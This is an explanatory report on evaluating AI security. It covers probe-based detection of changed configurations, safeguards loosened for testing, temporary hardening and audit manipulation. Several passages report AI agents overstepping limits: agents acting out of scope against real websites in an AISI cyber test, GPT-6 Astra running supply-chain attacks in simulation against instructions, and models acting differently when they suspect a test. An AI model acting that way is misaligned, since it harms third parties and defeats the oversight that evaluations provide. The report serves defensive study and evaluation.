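The cheapest way is to repeat fixed probes. These are messages that the evaluators send at regular intervals, in exactly the same form and with the same settings, to see whether the responses change. Borderline messages make the best probes. A greeting that the system always answers, or a blatant attack that it always blocks, will look the same after most changes, while a message near the filter's threshold tips over when the threshold moves a little. The probes should come from an account that the evaluators don't use for attacks, because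 an account with many flagged requests may get stricter treatment. The developer shouldn't see them in advance. (A system that recognises its auditors could pass any set of probes.)

Suppose that the system refuses 40 of 200 probes on day 1 and 70 of 200 on day 6. The refusal rate has gone from 20 to 35 per cent. To see whether chance could explain the rise, assume that nothing changed and pool the two days, which gives 110 refusals in 400, or 27.5 per cent. The test statistic *z* is the observed difference divided by the difference that chance would typically produce:

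z = (0.35 − 0.20) / √(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.15 / 0.0447 ≈ 3.4

If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would appear in fewer than one comparison in a thousand. The evaluators should treat the configuration as unknown and ask whether it has changed.

This formula treats the two days as separate samples, though the evaluators sent the same 200 messages both times. Counting the messages whose outcome switched is usually better. If 35 messages went from answered to refused and 5 went the other way, McNemar's test, which uses only these switches, gives (35 − 5) / √40, or about 4.7, which is stronger evidence from the same data. Counting switches also catches changes that the totals would hide. If 30 messages switched in each direction, the system would still refuse 40 of 200, yet 60 messages would have a new outcome. Some switching is normal because replies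 vary at random, so the evaluators should run the whole set twice on day 1 to learn how much to expect.

Frequent checks raise more false alarms. At 1.96, the usual cut-off for a single comparison, 15 independent daily checks of an unchanged system would have a 54 per cent chance of raising at least one. Raising the cut-off to about 2.9 keeps the overall chance near 5 per cent, and the value of 3.4 still exceeds it. Small changes will usually go undetected at either cut-off. Even at the lower one, comparing two rounds of 200 probes has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 32 per cent, but will usually miss a rise from 20 to 25 per cent.

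Running the probes every day is still worthwhile, because the more precisely evaluators can date a change, the less work they lose. If the system refused 41 probes on day 5 and 70 on day 6, only the attempts since the day 5 check are in doubt. If the evaluators had run the probes only on days 1 and 6, they couldn't say which configuration they tested in between.

The test does not identify the cause, but the wording of the refusals often helps. Many filters return one standard sentence, while a model tends to vary its wording. If the extra refusals all use the filter's sentence, the evaluators should ask about the filter's threshold first. If a fresh account still gets only 40 refusals, the developer's account rules have probably restricted the old one. The evaluators should also rule out a change of their own, such as a new default in their attack software, before accusing anyone. After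 that, they need the deployment records promised in the test agreement.

### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

Counting refusals ignores most of what a reply contains, so it could miss a supplier replacing the model behind an API with a smaller or compressed one that refuses at the same rate but writes differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more general test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). A language model can give many replies to one prompt, each with some probability, so the test checks whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution.

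The evaluator collects several replies to each of a list of prompts from a trusted copy of the model (set A) and from the interface under suspicion (set B). A similarity score for pairs of texts then gives a distance between the sets:

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S(A, A) is the average similarity of two replies within set A, S(B, B) is the same for set B, and S(A, B) is the average similarity between a reply from A and a reply from B. If both sets come from the same model, replies are about as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To judge whether chance could explain the value of D, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the labels A and B among replies to the same prompt and recalculates D each time. If only 1 shuffle in 100 gives a value as large as the original, a difference between the sets is a more likely explanation than chance. Gao and colleagues applied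 their test to 31 interfaces from companies that served Meta's openly published Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

An evaluator of a closed model usually has no trusted copy, so the replies from day 1 have to serve as set A. The test can then detect only changes made since day 1. If the developer swapped in a more cautious model the week before, no later comparison will detect the swap.

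A positive result also doesn't prove that the system has become easier or harder to attack, because new hardware, compressed weights or an edited system prompt can change the replies without making it so. The supplier may still have made changes when the test finds none, since the test covers only the prompts on the list. It can't detect account bans or a filter that none of those prompts triggers.

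Partial substitution is particularly hard to detect. If the supplier sends one request in ten to a different model, the expected value of D is a hundredth of what a complete swap would produce, because D shrinks with the square of the share. Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting compressed models and random mixing. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word works better, but many interfaces don't supply them. For a security test, access to the deployment records is more useful than any of these methods, and the statistics mainly help testers decide when to insist on seeing those records.

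### Changes on the evaluator's side

Security evaluators need to report changes to their own methods, as CONSORT requires of the people running a trial. Each attempt should be logged with identifiers for both the system and the test setup, for example C2/E1. The evaluator moves from E1 to E2 after changing the attack set, the computing budget, the tools, the test environment or the scoring rule.

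METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how much a change in analysis alone can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. It fits a curve to the results of about 230 tasks:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Until 3 March 2026 METR's software mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models the 50 per cent point lies near the end of the task range, where few tasks constrain the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the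 penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent, although the models and their attempts had not changed.

In another example from the post, METR's analyst altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's figure by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' figures changed by 5 to 10 per cent. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. That is a good reason to give the task set its own version, as METR did in January when it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and called the result *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

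METR could correct its mistake for every model at once because it had kept the results of the individual attempts. Evaluators with saved records can also apply most scoring changes to earlier attempts. If the mail assistant's evaluators decide that leaking half the secret code also counts as a success, they can rescore all 400 attempts in an afternoon, provided they have saved the transcripts.

A change to the test environment is harder to deal with, because attempts made in the old environment can't show what would have happened in the new one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) made such a change in autumn 2026. It had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July test in which, according to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their scope in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports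 that the institute has tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations, and can now resume most of them. Under the plan described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, internet access now needs a justification, and the monitoring is meant to block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

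These are sensible precautions, but any of them could alter a score. An agent that could download a tool in July may be unable to in October. If monitoring stops a run, the evaluator also has to decide how to count it. Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 challenges and the monitor stops its runs on 8 of the others. The success rate is 52 per cent if the evaluator counts those 8 as failures and 57 per cent if it leaves them out. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and enter it in the log.

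The evaluator can connect results from before and after such a change by running an older model in the new environment. Suppose an older model solved 46 of 100 challenges in July and solves 37 in October, when a new model solves 52. The new model's lead is 15 challenges, whereas comparing its score with the July figure would have given 6. This method works only if the older model is unchanged, which the evaluator can check with fixed probes. The evaluator still can't tell what the new model would have scored with open internet access, since a more capable agent might have made better use of it.

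## Safeguards switched off or loosened for the test

Evaluators themselves request some of the largest changes in a change log. They often have to ask the developer to turn off a safeguard so they can learn what a model can do or how well one filter works. The results then come from a configuration that most users will never have, and how far they apply to normal operation depends on what was turned off and why.

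### Measuring the capability behind the safeguards

When a model refuses a question, the evaluator can't tell whether the model knew the answer. One biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that is hard to find in print. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent as its warning level. Astra scored 63 per cent but refused many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90 per cent, which OpenAI reports as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which would give about 86 per cent here. Astra therefore falls well below the warning level or above it, depending on how the evaluator treats refusals.

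A helpful-only model is not trained to refuse, so refusals are much less likely to lower its scores. If testers turn off only the filters, the model itself can still refuse. SecureBio tested Astra's capabilities with OpenAI's production classifiers off, but the virology scores came from a pre-release version that could still refuse. Reporting only that "safeguards were off" would leave out the possible refusals.

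A capability result doesn't measure how likely the safeguards are to fail. It may also be too low, since the model could score higher with better tools or a larger budget.

Evaluators sometimes weaken the target as well as the model's safeguards. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to be hard to break into. The journalist Vishal Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The models' safeguards were off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other conditions that helped them: no security team was watching, one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the test environment, and a router mistake let the models reach internal services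 from the start. These conditions would have helped a human intruder too.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's response that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests. That is a fair caution about applying the result to the released product, but it doesn't change the finding about the model's capability. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same network.

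### Testing one layer alone

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests for Astra on the model directly, without the filters that protect it in normal use. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3 per cent. Sol's figure does not measure how safe the product was in use, because the test excluded its filters and OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. The comparison is good evidence that Astra's trained refusals are much stronger than Sol's against attacks of this kind. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so memorised attacks are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

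Evaluators can't work out how well the full safeguard stack performs by multiplying the results of tests on single layers. Suppose the model's refusals miss 10 per cent of attacks and a filter also misses 10 per cent. Together they miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if the same attacks get past both. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. Evaluators can learn whether this works only by attacking the layers together.

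### Working without account bans

Evaluators repeatedly send forbidden requests, so working account bans would stop the test. Disabling the bans saves time and leaves the model and filters unchanged, but the evaluator no longer learns when an ordinary attacker would have been banned.

The developer can preserve that information by running the ban system in a record-only mode, which logs when it would have closed the account but lets the testers continue. Once the testers have a finished attack, they can run it from a new account with bans back on. This second trial covers the case of an attacker who gets a finished method from someone else.

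### OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail how AISI used all three kinds of loosening in its work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards, including those of ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The work was continuous and not tied to either launch.

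| What OpenAI provided | What it allowed AISI to do | What an outside attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed | Get past the model's refusals and study what lies behind them | A model that refuses |
| Prototype safeguards | Attack defences before their release | Only the released version |
| Internal policy on biological misuse | Know where OpenAI draws the line | Guesses based on what gets blocked |
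| The reasoning of the safety monitors | See why a monitor allowed or blocked something | At most, the block itself |
| Selected mitigations disabled | Test single components | All of the layers at once |
| Account bans disabled | Continue after many flagged requests | The risk of losing each account |

The monitors in the table are AI models that review conversations, and their reasoning is the text they write before reaching a decision. Testers could read that text and the internal policy, but the defences stayed at full strength. An attack developed with this inside knowledge may therefore work against the full system for anyone who later learns it. If an attack works only with a filter off, it may fail once the filter is back on.

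AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened between rounds. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI used AISI's results to build custom configurations for further tests. AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected its policy enforcement, and trained some classifiers further. It also measured and improved its monitors against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and with automated methods. Tests of the whole product revealed ways for harmful content to enter or leave without triggering moderation.

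OpenAI notes that these conditions differ from those a real attacker would face, and that they helped AISI find failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. The late attacks on the full moderation stack triggered many flags, and OpenAI bases its claim about normal operation on them. It could count those flags because flagging stayed on when the bans were disabled.

OpenAI doesn't say under which conditions AISI found each reported vulnerability, so a reader can't tell how many of them an ordinary user could have exploited. Anyone who finds an unmoderated route into the product may be able to use it, whereas a weakness in one filter may matter little as long as another filter covers it.

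AISI's short statement on the work, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that AISI had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details. AISI's judgement that the safeguards became substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's account.

### Disclosing test conditions after an incident

In AISI's July 2026 cyber evaluation, agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. In its incident report, AISI describes the deliberate internet access and disabled cyber classifiers as "conditions that do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". It adds that the tested configurations are not commercially available and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

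This is good disclosure, partly because AISI gives a reason for each condition. It wanted to measure the models' maximum capability and to give the agents the resources of a capable human attacker. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also mentions both conditions.

AISI also reports mistakes unrelated to the loosened safeguards. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled this behaviour, but it doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain it, because agents sometimes went out of scope even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

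Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. These counts can't be read as rates, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents reused what an earlier one had left online.

It is also impossible to tell from these runs how much the missing classifiers contributed. AISI would need to run the same tasks with the classifiers on to find out. The actions on real websites would have been impossible without internet access, whether the classifiers were on or off.

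### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

After July, AISI built a safer evaluation to study the same problem. It imitates a difficult cyber task in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the response to each of the tested model's actions, so the tested model can't reach a real system. AISI counted how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack on software outside the task's scope. Such an attack reaches a target through software that the target depends on.

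GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested Astra before its release, with its cyber classifiers off. AISI included "in simulations" in the title of its own post, a simple way to report a test condition alongside a finding.

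The system card, published 25 days earlier, has different figures from AISI's work. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Averaging these figures with the 29.2 per cent would be unsound, because the runs and the definition of the behaviour may differ. But they show that the result is sensitive to the instructions. Clearer wording cut Astra's rate by a factor of 30, while the rates for Astra and Sol in the later figures differ by a factor of less than 5.

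The results support only the limited claim that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulation more often than its predecessors when its classifiers were off and it was given a hard cyber task. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automatic reply. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the finding would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real settings. However, AISI notes that models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting in them.

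Whether Astra or Sol is safer clearly depends on the task, so a general claim that Astra is less safe would go too far. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, using simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In another OpenAI test, run without production cyber safeguards, the models worked on difficult hacking tasks with an off-limits system within reach. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to break into that system in 59.6 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI has an interest in these results, and in the coding tasks Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test more often than Sol's did.

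AISI's simulation does not show how often attacks would occur in the deployed product. Estimating that would also require knowing how often users set tasks like these and what share of the attacks the safeguards would miss. If the classifiers stopped 95 per cent of attacks, the rate on such tasks would fall from 29.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If they stopped half, it would fall to 14.6 per cent. Both figures assume that a blocked model stops there, though it might try something else. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that does not show how often they would succeed.

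### Whether loosened results are unrealistic

A developer can reasonably object that results like these come from a system no customer can buy, and is right about the rates. The 29.2 per cent figure doesn't measure the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack someone, and a headline that leaves out the classifiers could lead readers to think it does.

Switched-off safeguards are a weak reason to ignore a test's results, because some people do get past the safeguards. In December 2025 the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology) summarised two years of tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards on every system in some way, although the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between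 model generations. Needing several hours is a much smaller obstacle to a patient criminal than to a casual user. Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent, so OpenAI's outside testers measure any loss of capability when they assess a jailbreak. A result with the safeguards off is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what a jailbreaker could get from the model than as a forecast.

Some users have looser safeguards in normal operation, such as those with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI offers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. With standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4 per cent of requests to write a small program that proves a flaw can be exploited, compared with 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Someone who steals such a user's account gets the same looser safeguards. Daybreak Blue still has substantial safeguards, since Astra fully completes only 3.5 per cent of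 the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

Safeguards may also have gaps or act late. Astra's monitor for unauthorised actions by the model doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. Where it does run, it runs while the agent is working, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes.

The July incident is perhaps the best answer to the objection, because the agents' actions targeted real people and organisations even though the configuration was unavailable to the public. A system with loosened safeguards and an internet connection is in use even if only evaluators are using it. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents in research or privileged settings as well as from misuse of public models.

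An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by testing with safeguards both off and on. SecureBio measured Astra's biological capabilities with the classifiers off, then tested a safeguarded configuration. That configuration refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The capability scores indicate how much the model could help if a harmful request got through, and the refusal scores indicate how many get through, at least for the requests on SecureBio's list.

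### What to report for each loosened safeguard

The change log already contains times, identifiers and attempt numbers. An entry for a loosened safeguard needs more details, shown here for the mail assistant whose developer turned off the filter on incoming mail.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| What was loosened, and how far | Incoming-mail filter, completely off |
| What stayed on | The model's refusals; account bans in record-only mode |
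| Reason | To test whether the model itself resists hostile emails |
| Who had the loosened version | Two test accounts; no customers |
| Extra knowledge given to testers | The filter's categories, but not its scores |
| Other unusual conditions | Invented mailbox; no limit on emails per hour |
| Results with the safeguard off and on | 61 and 24 successes in 100 attempts |
| Normal users with the same setting | None |
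| Proof of restoration | 30 known hostile emails blocked again, from test and ordinary accounts; log attached |

Which safeguards stayed on is the detail readers most often have to guess, and the STREAM reporting standard for AI evaluations also covers it. If nobody tested the system with a safeguard on, the report should leave that result blank and make no claim about how the system behaves in normal operation.

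Evaluators need separate evidence that a safeguard has been restored, because a drop in successful attacks can have another cause. Attacks on the mail assistant succeeded 61 per cent of the time with the filter off and 3 per cent of the time in the next configuration, but the approval rule in that configuration could have stopped nearly all of the attacks by itself. The evaluators therefore have to test the filter directly. Before loosening it, they save 30 emails that it reliably blocks, and afterwards they resend those emails and check the filter's log for the blocks.

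Thirty emails are enough to catch a fairly small gap. If the developer restored the filter on nine servers out of ten, and each email goes to a random server, the chance that all 30 miss the faulty server is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The evaluators should send the emails from a test account, to check that its exemption has ended, and from an ordinary account, to check that the loosening hasn't spread to customers.

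After a test with a helpful-only model, the evaluators try their old access key to confirm that it no longer works. After a test with account bans turned off, they can send flagged requests from one retired test account until the system closes it. Someone other than the engineer who made the change should sign the result of each check.

Published reports tend to leave out when, or whether, safeguards were restored after the test. OpenAI gives no date for restoring the mitigations and bans it disabled for AISI in 2025. AISI's incident report describes how quickly AISI stopped the July runs and cut internal access to the most capable models, but not what happened to the classifier settings afterwards. Neither omission is evidence that any safeguard stayed off. If the safeguards were loosened only on AISI's accounts, the public never had access to the loosened settings, and one sentence saying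 so would settle the question.

The evaluators should repeat the check about a week later, because the next software release may install an old settings file in which the filter is still off.

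## Temporary hardening

Developers have good reason to disclose that they loosened a safeguard, because doing so makes a system look weaker than it is in normal use. Temporary hardening makes the system look stronger, so a developer gets a better result by not disclosing it. Evaluators therefore need to know how to recognize temporary hardening and what drawbacks it has for users.

### What a developer can tighten

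The pharmacy could harden its assistant for a test in at least six ways.

| Form | Example | What ordinary customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter threshold | The input filter blocks at 0.50 instead of 0.90 | More refusals of honest questions |
| Disabled tool | No web search | Answers without current information |
| Blocked links | The assistant can't open pages outside the pharmacy's site | Failed requests to read a manufacturer's leaflet |
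| Extra human reviewers | Two pharmacists check flagged replies before they go out | Slower answers |
| Bans aimed at the testers | Their accounts close after 3 flagged requests instead of 20 | Nothing |
| Prompt patch for the testers' own attack | A line in the system prompt against questions "for a nursing exam" | Almost nothing |

A hash of the settings file would detect the new threshold but not the extra pharmacists, because a manager can move two people to another desk without changing any settings. The change log should therefore cover staffing as well as software.

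The pharmacy could leave a ban or a prompt patch aimed at the testers in place for months without a complaint, because it affects hardly anyone else, whereas a stricter threshold or a missing tool affects every customer. The patch in the table is also weak, since an attacker who claims to be writing a novel would get past it.

### Protecting users or improving the result

Some hardening during a test is clearly right. If a stranger starts using a jailbreak on the live site in the second week, the pharmacy should tighten its filter that evening. If the evaluators discover that the order lookup shows other people's prescriptions, the pharmacy should switch the lookup off until its engineers have fixed it.

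Developers also strengthen defences for reasons unrelated to evaluation results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes stricter safety requirements that followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was responding to a breach and presents the work as continuing, so this is not temporary hardening. An evaluator testing an affected system at the time would still have needed the changes logged.

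The bad reason for hardening is to score better. Evaluators can rarely prove that motive, but records can provide evidence. If outside attacks prompted a change, the monitoring logs should show those attacks, and the change should protect all customers. A change that began the day before the test and covers only the testers' accounts is much harder to explain. Evaluators can also ask what the pharmacy would have done if a stranger had sent the same messages. It bans any customer after 20 flagged requests, so closing a tester's account after 20 is normal operation, but closing it after 3 is hardening.

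The motive affects how far the evaluator should trust the developer next time, but not the success rate.

### The cost to honest users

The pharmacy that tightened its filter from 0.90 to 0.50 for the test week can also measure how the change affected its customers. For example, the evaluators could run 1,000 honest messages from ordinary traffic through the filter at both thresholds and compare the results.

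| | Usual threshold (0.90) | Test week (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 30 of 200 (15%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Blocked honest messages | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |

If customers send 20,000 honest messages a day, the filter blocks 200 of them at the usual threshold and 1,800 at the strict threshold used in the test week. If blocks are independent, a customer who sends five messages has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one block at the usual threshold and a 38 per cent chance at the strict one. With 40 attacks a day, the strict threshold prevents about five successful attacks and blocks some 300 more honest messages for each one it prevents. The pharmacy can't keep blocking this many messages, many of them from customers who want to know whether two medicines are safe together.

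A report needs to give both rates for both thresholds. A filter that blocks every message would let no attack through, so readers can't tell from the attack rate alone whether a defence is good or has made the product useless.

The filter gives a message the same score at either threshold, so saved scores show which honest messages each setting would block. Measuring the attacks takes more work, because those the strict filter stopped never reached the model. The evaluators have to send them again at 0.90 to learn which would have succeeded. Even then, 15 per cent may be too low, because the evaluators spent their week working around the strict filter, which ordinary attackers don't face.

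The rise in blocked messages also tends to expose this kind of hardening, because it appears in production logs and customer complaints and starts and stops with the test. The fixed probes that evaluators send every day may show it too.

### Weapons scanners, a leaderboard and diesel cars

Evolv sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. A scanner's sensitivity setting works much like a filter threshold, since a higher setting catches more weapons but also stops more people carrying laptops. In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners. In one example, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises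 the complaint as alleging that the scanners didn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

Evolv had advertised an "independent" field test by NCS⁴, a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi. IPVM, which publishes research on security equipment, obtained the full test report and found that the scanner detected 53 per cent of knives, even though the testers had used one of the highest sensitivity settings. NBC Chicago puts the figure at 58 per cent and reports that the public version had 25 pages, while the withheld version had 52. The testers did not try laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, which would have shown how often the high setting caused false alarms. NCS⁴ also dropped an item on the effect of changing the sensitivity, explaining that the evaluators had given no feedback on it.

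The FTC's claims are allegations that led to a proposed settlement, and the evidence for the high test setting comes from IPVM. Evolv replied that nobody had altered the scores and that publishing the details would help attackers. NCS⁴ said that its exercises do not validate products. Customers can sometimes use a high setting. An Evolv brochure describes a customer whose scanners had an alert rate of about 5 per cent on level D. The customer later moved to the more sensitive levels E and F, with alert rates of 2 to 6 per cent, but only after buying newer scanners and sending bags through a separate X-ray machine.

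Meta's Llama 4 is an example from AI, but not from security. On LMArena, people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced a score of 1417 for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Willison (2025) reproduces a post in which LMArena then said that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Based on more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena released, The Decoder (2025) reports that the customised model wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put the public version in 32nd place.

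Meta partly disclosed the difference. Its announcement, which Willison also quotes, mentions "an experimental chat version", and the model's name on LMArena included the word "Experimental". LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta never said that the score didn't apply to the model people could download, which readers needed to know.

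Volkswagen built the change into its cars. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US environmental regulator EPA, reports that software in about 590,000 diesel vehicles recognised an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. By then, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), EPA had added screening for such software to its checks and no longer relied only on laboratory tests.

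Only the Evolv case concerns security, and it involves physical security. The Llama 4 and Volkswagen cases show how a tested version can differ from the one in use. There is no well-known public case of a developer temporarily hardening a frontier AI system for a security test, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders seldom see a system's settings from before and after a test.

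### Platforms that answer their auditors differently

Researchers have studied a similar problem in audits of online platforms, mostly fairness audits. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) defines audit manipulation as a platform deliberately changing its answers to a regulator without changing its answers to other users. The paper points out that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives a platform time to prepare.

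*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation into how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads before the regulators could find them. The library then looked clean, although Meta had not introduced systematic scam filtering. Similarly, a prompt patch written for the testers' own attacks makes an AI system look secure in the test without fixing the wider weakness.

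Changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor checks whether a lender's model approves two groups of 200 people at similar rates. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point. To hide a gap that exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point, the lender has to change only 2 of the 400 answers.

An auditor can mix in *k* check questions whose true answers it already knows. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching a platform that falsifies *m* of *n* answers as

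P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where *q* is the probability that the platform fails to recognise a check question. With 20 unrecognisable checks, the lender's two false answers have only about a 10 per cent chance of discovery.

Hardening against attacks usually has to change far more replies. To reduce successful attacks from 30 to 4, the pharmacy must change the outcome of at least 26 attempts in 200. If the evaluators already know the normal outcome of 20 randomly chosen attempts, they have a 94 per cent chance of noticing the change, or 74 per cent if the pharmacy recognises half of the checks. However, the formula assumes that each question has one fixed answer. A language model may answer the same message in different ways, so a single mismatch does not prove that the pharmacy changed the system.

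The checks also have to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. Prompts from a public benchmark therefore make poor checks. Godinot and colleagues propose that the platform first answer a much larger set of questions. The auditor would then use a cryptographic method to collect some of the answers without revealing which ones. To deceive the auditor, the platform would have to falsify answers across the whole set, which makes detection more likely.

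Secrecy doesn't help an auditor who can reach the platform only through an interface made for audits. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), such an auditor can't detect manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold, and the auditor's conclusions apply only to the interface, not the platform. The auditor needs a second source to compare with the interface.

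### Unlinked accounts, surprise timing and real traffic

For a chatbot, a second source can be an account that the developer can't connect with the evaluators. It needs its own email address, payment card, device and network connection. The evaluators send the same messages from this account and from a declared one, and compare the outcomes. Bans and filters aimed at the evaluators should show up as differences.

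*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) warns that such auditors must resemble ordinary users in everything the provider can observe, including timing and patterns of use. A new account that sends 200 borderline messages at three in the morning would be easy to identify. Researchers who audit recommendation systems sometimes recruit real users, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that this is difficult to scale and gives the auditor little control over users' profiles and histories. The paper instead uses AI agents to run synthetic accounts on a live platform. Security evaluators could do the same if the test agreement allows undisclosed accounts. Someone outside the developer's filter team should hold a sealed list of these accounts in case one triggers a report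 to the police.

Surprise timing works best against hardening that makes the system worse for users. If the pharmacy knows only that the test will take two weeks between June and August, it would have to block 9 per cent of honest messages all summer to be sure of a good result. Surprise timing does not help against an automatic switch like Volkswagen's, which detects the test whenever it happens.

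Evaluators can use samples of real traffic to check how the filter treated people who had no part in the test. They can take ordinary conversations from before, during and after the test, with names removed, and compare how many were blocked. They should choose the days and conversation numbers themselves, because *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists biased sampling as one way to cheat an audit. The paper also covers platforms that work through a colluding auditor, which none of the precautions above would help against. The FTC alleges something similar about Evolv, which it says helped design the advertised test and worked with the testers to remove unfavourable information.

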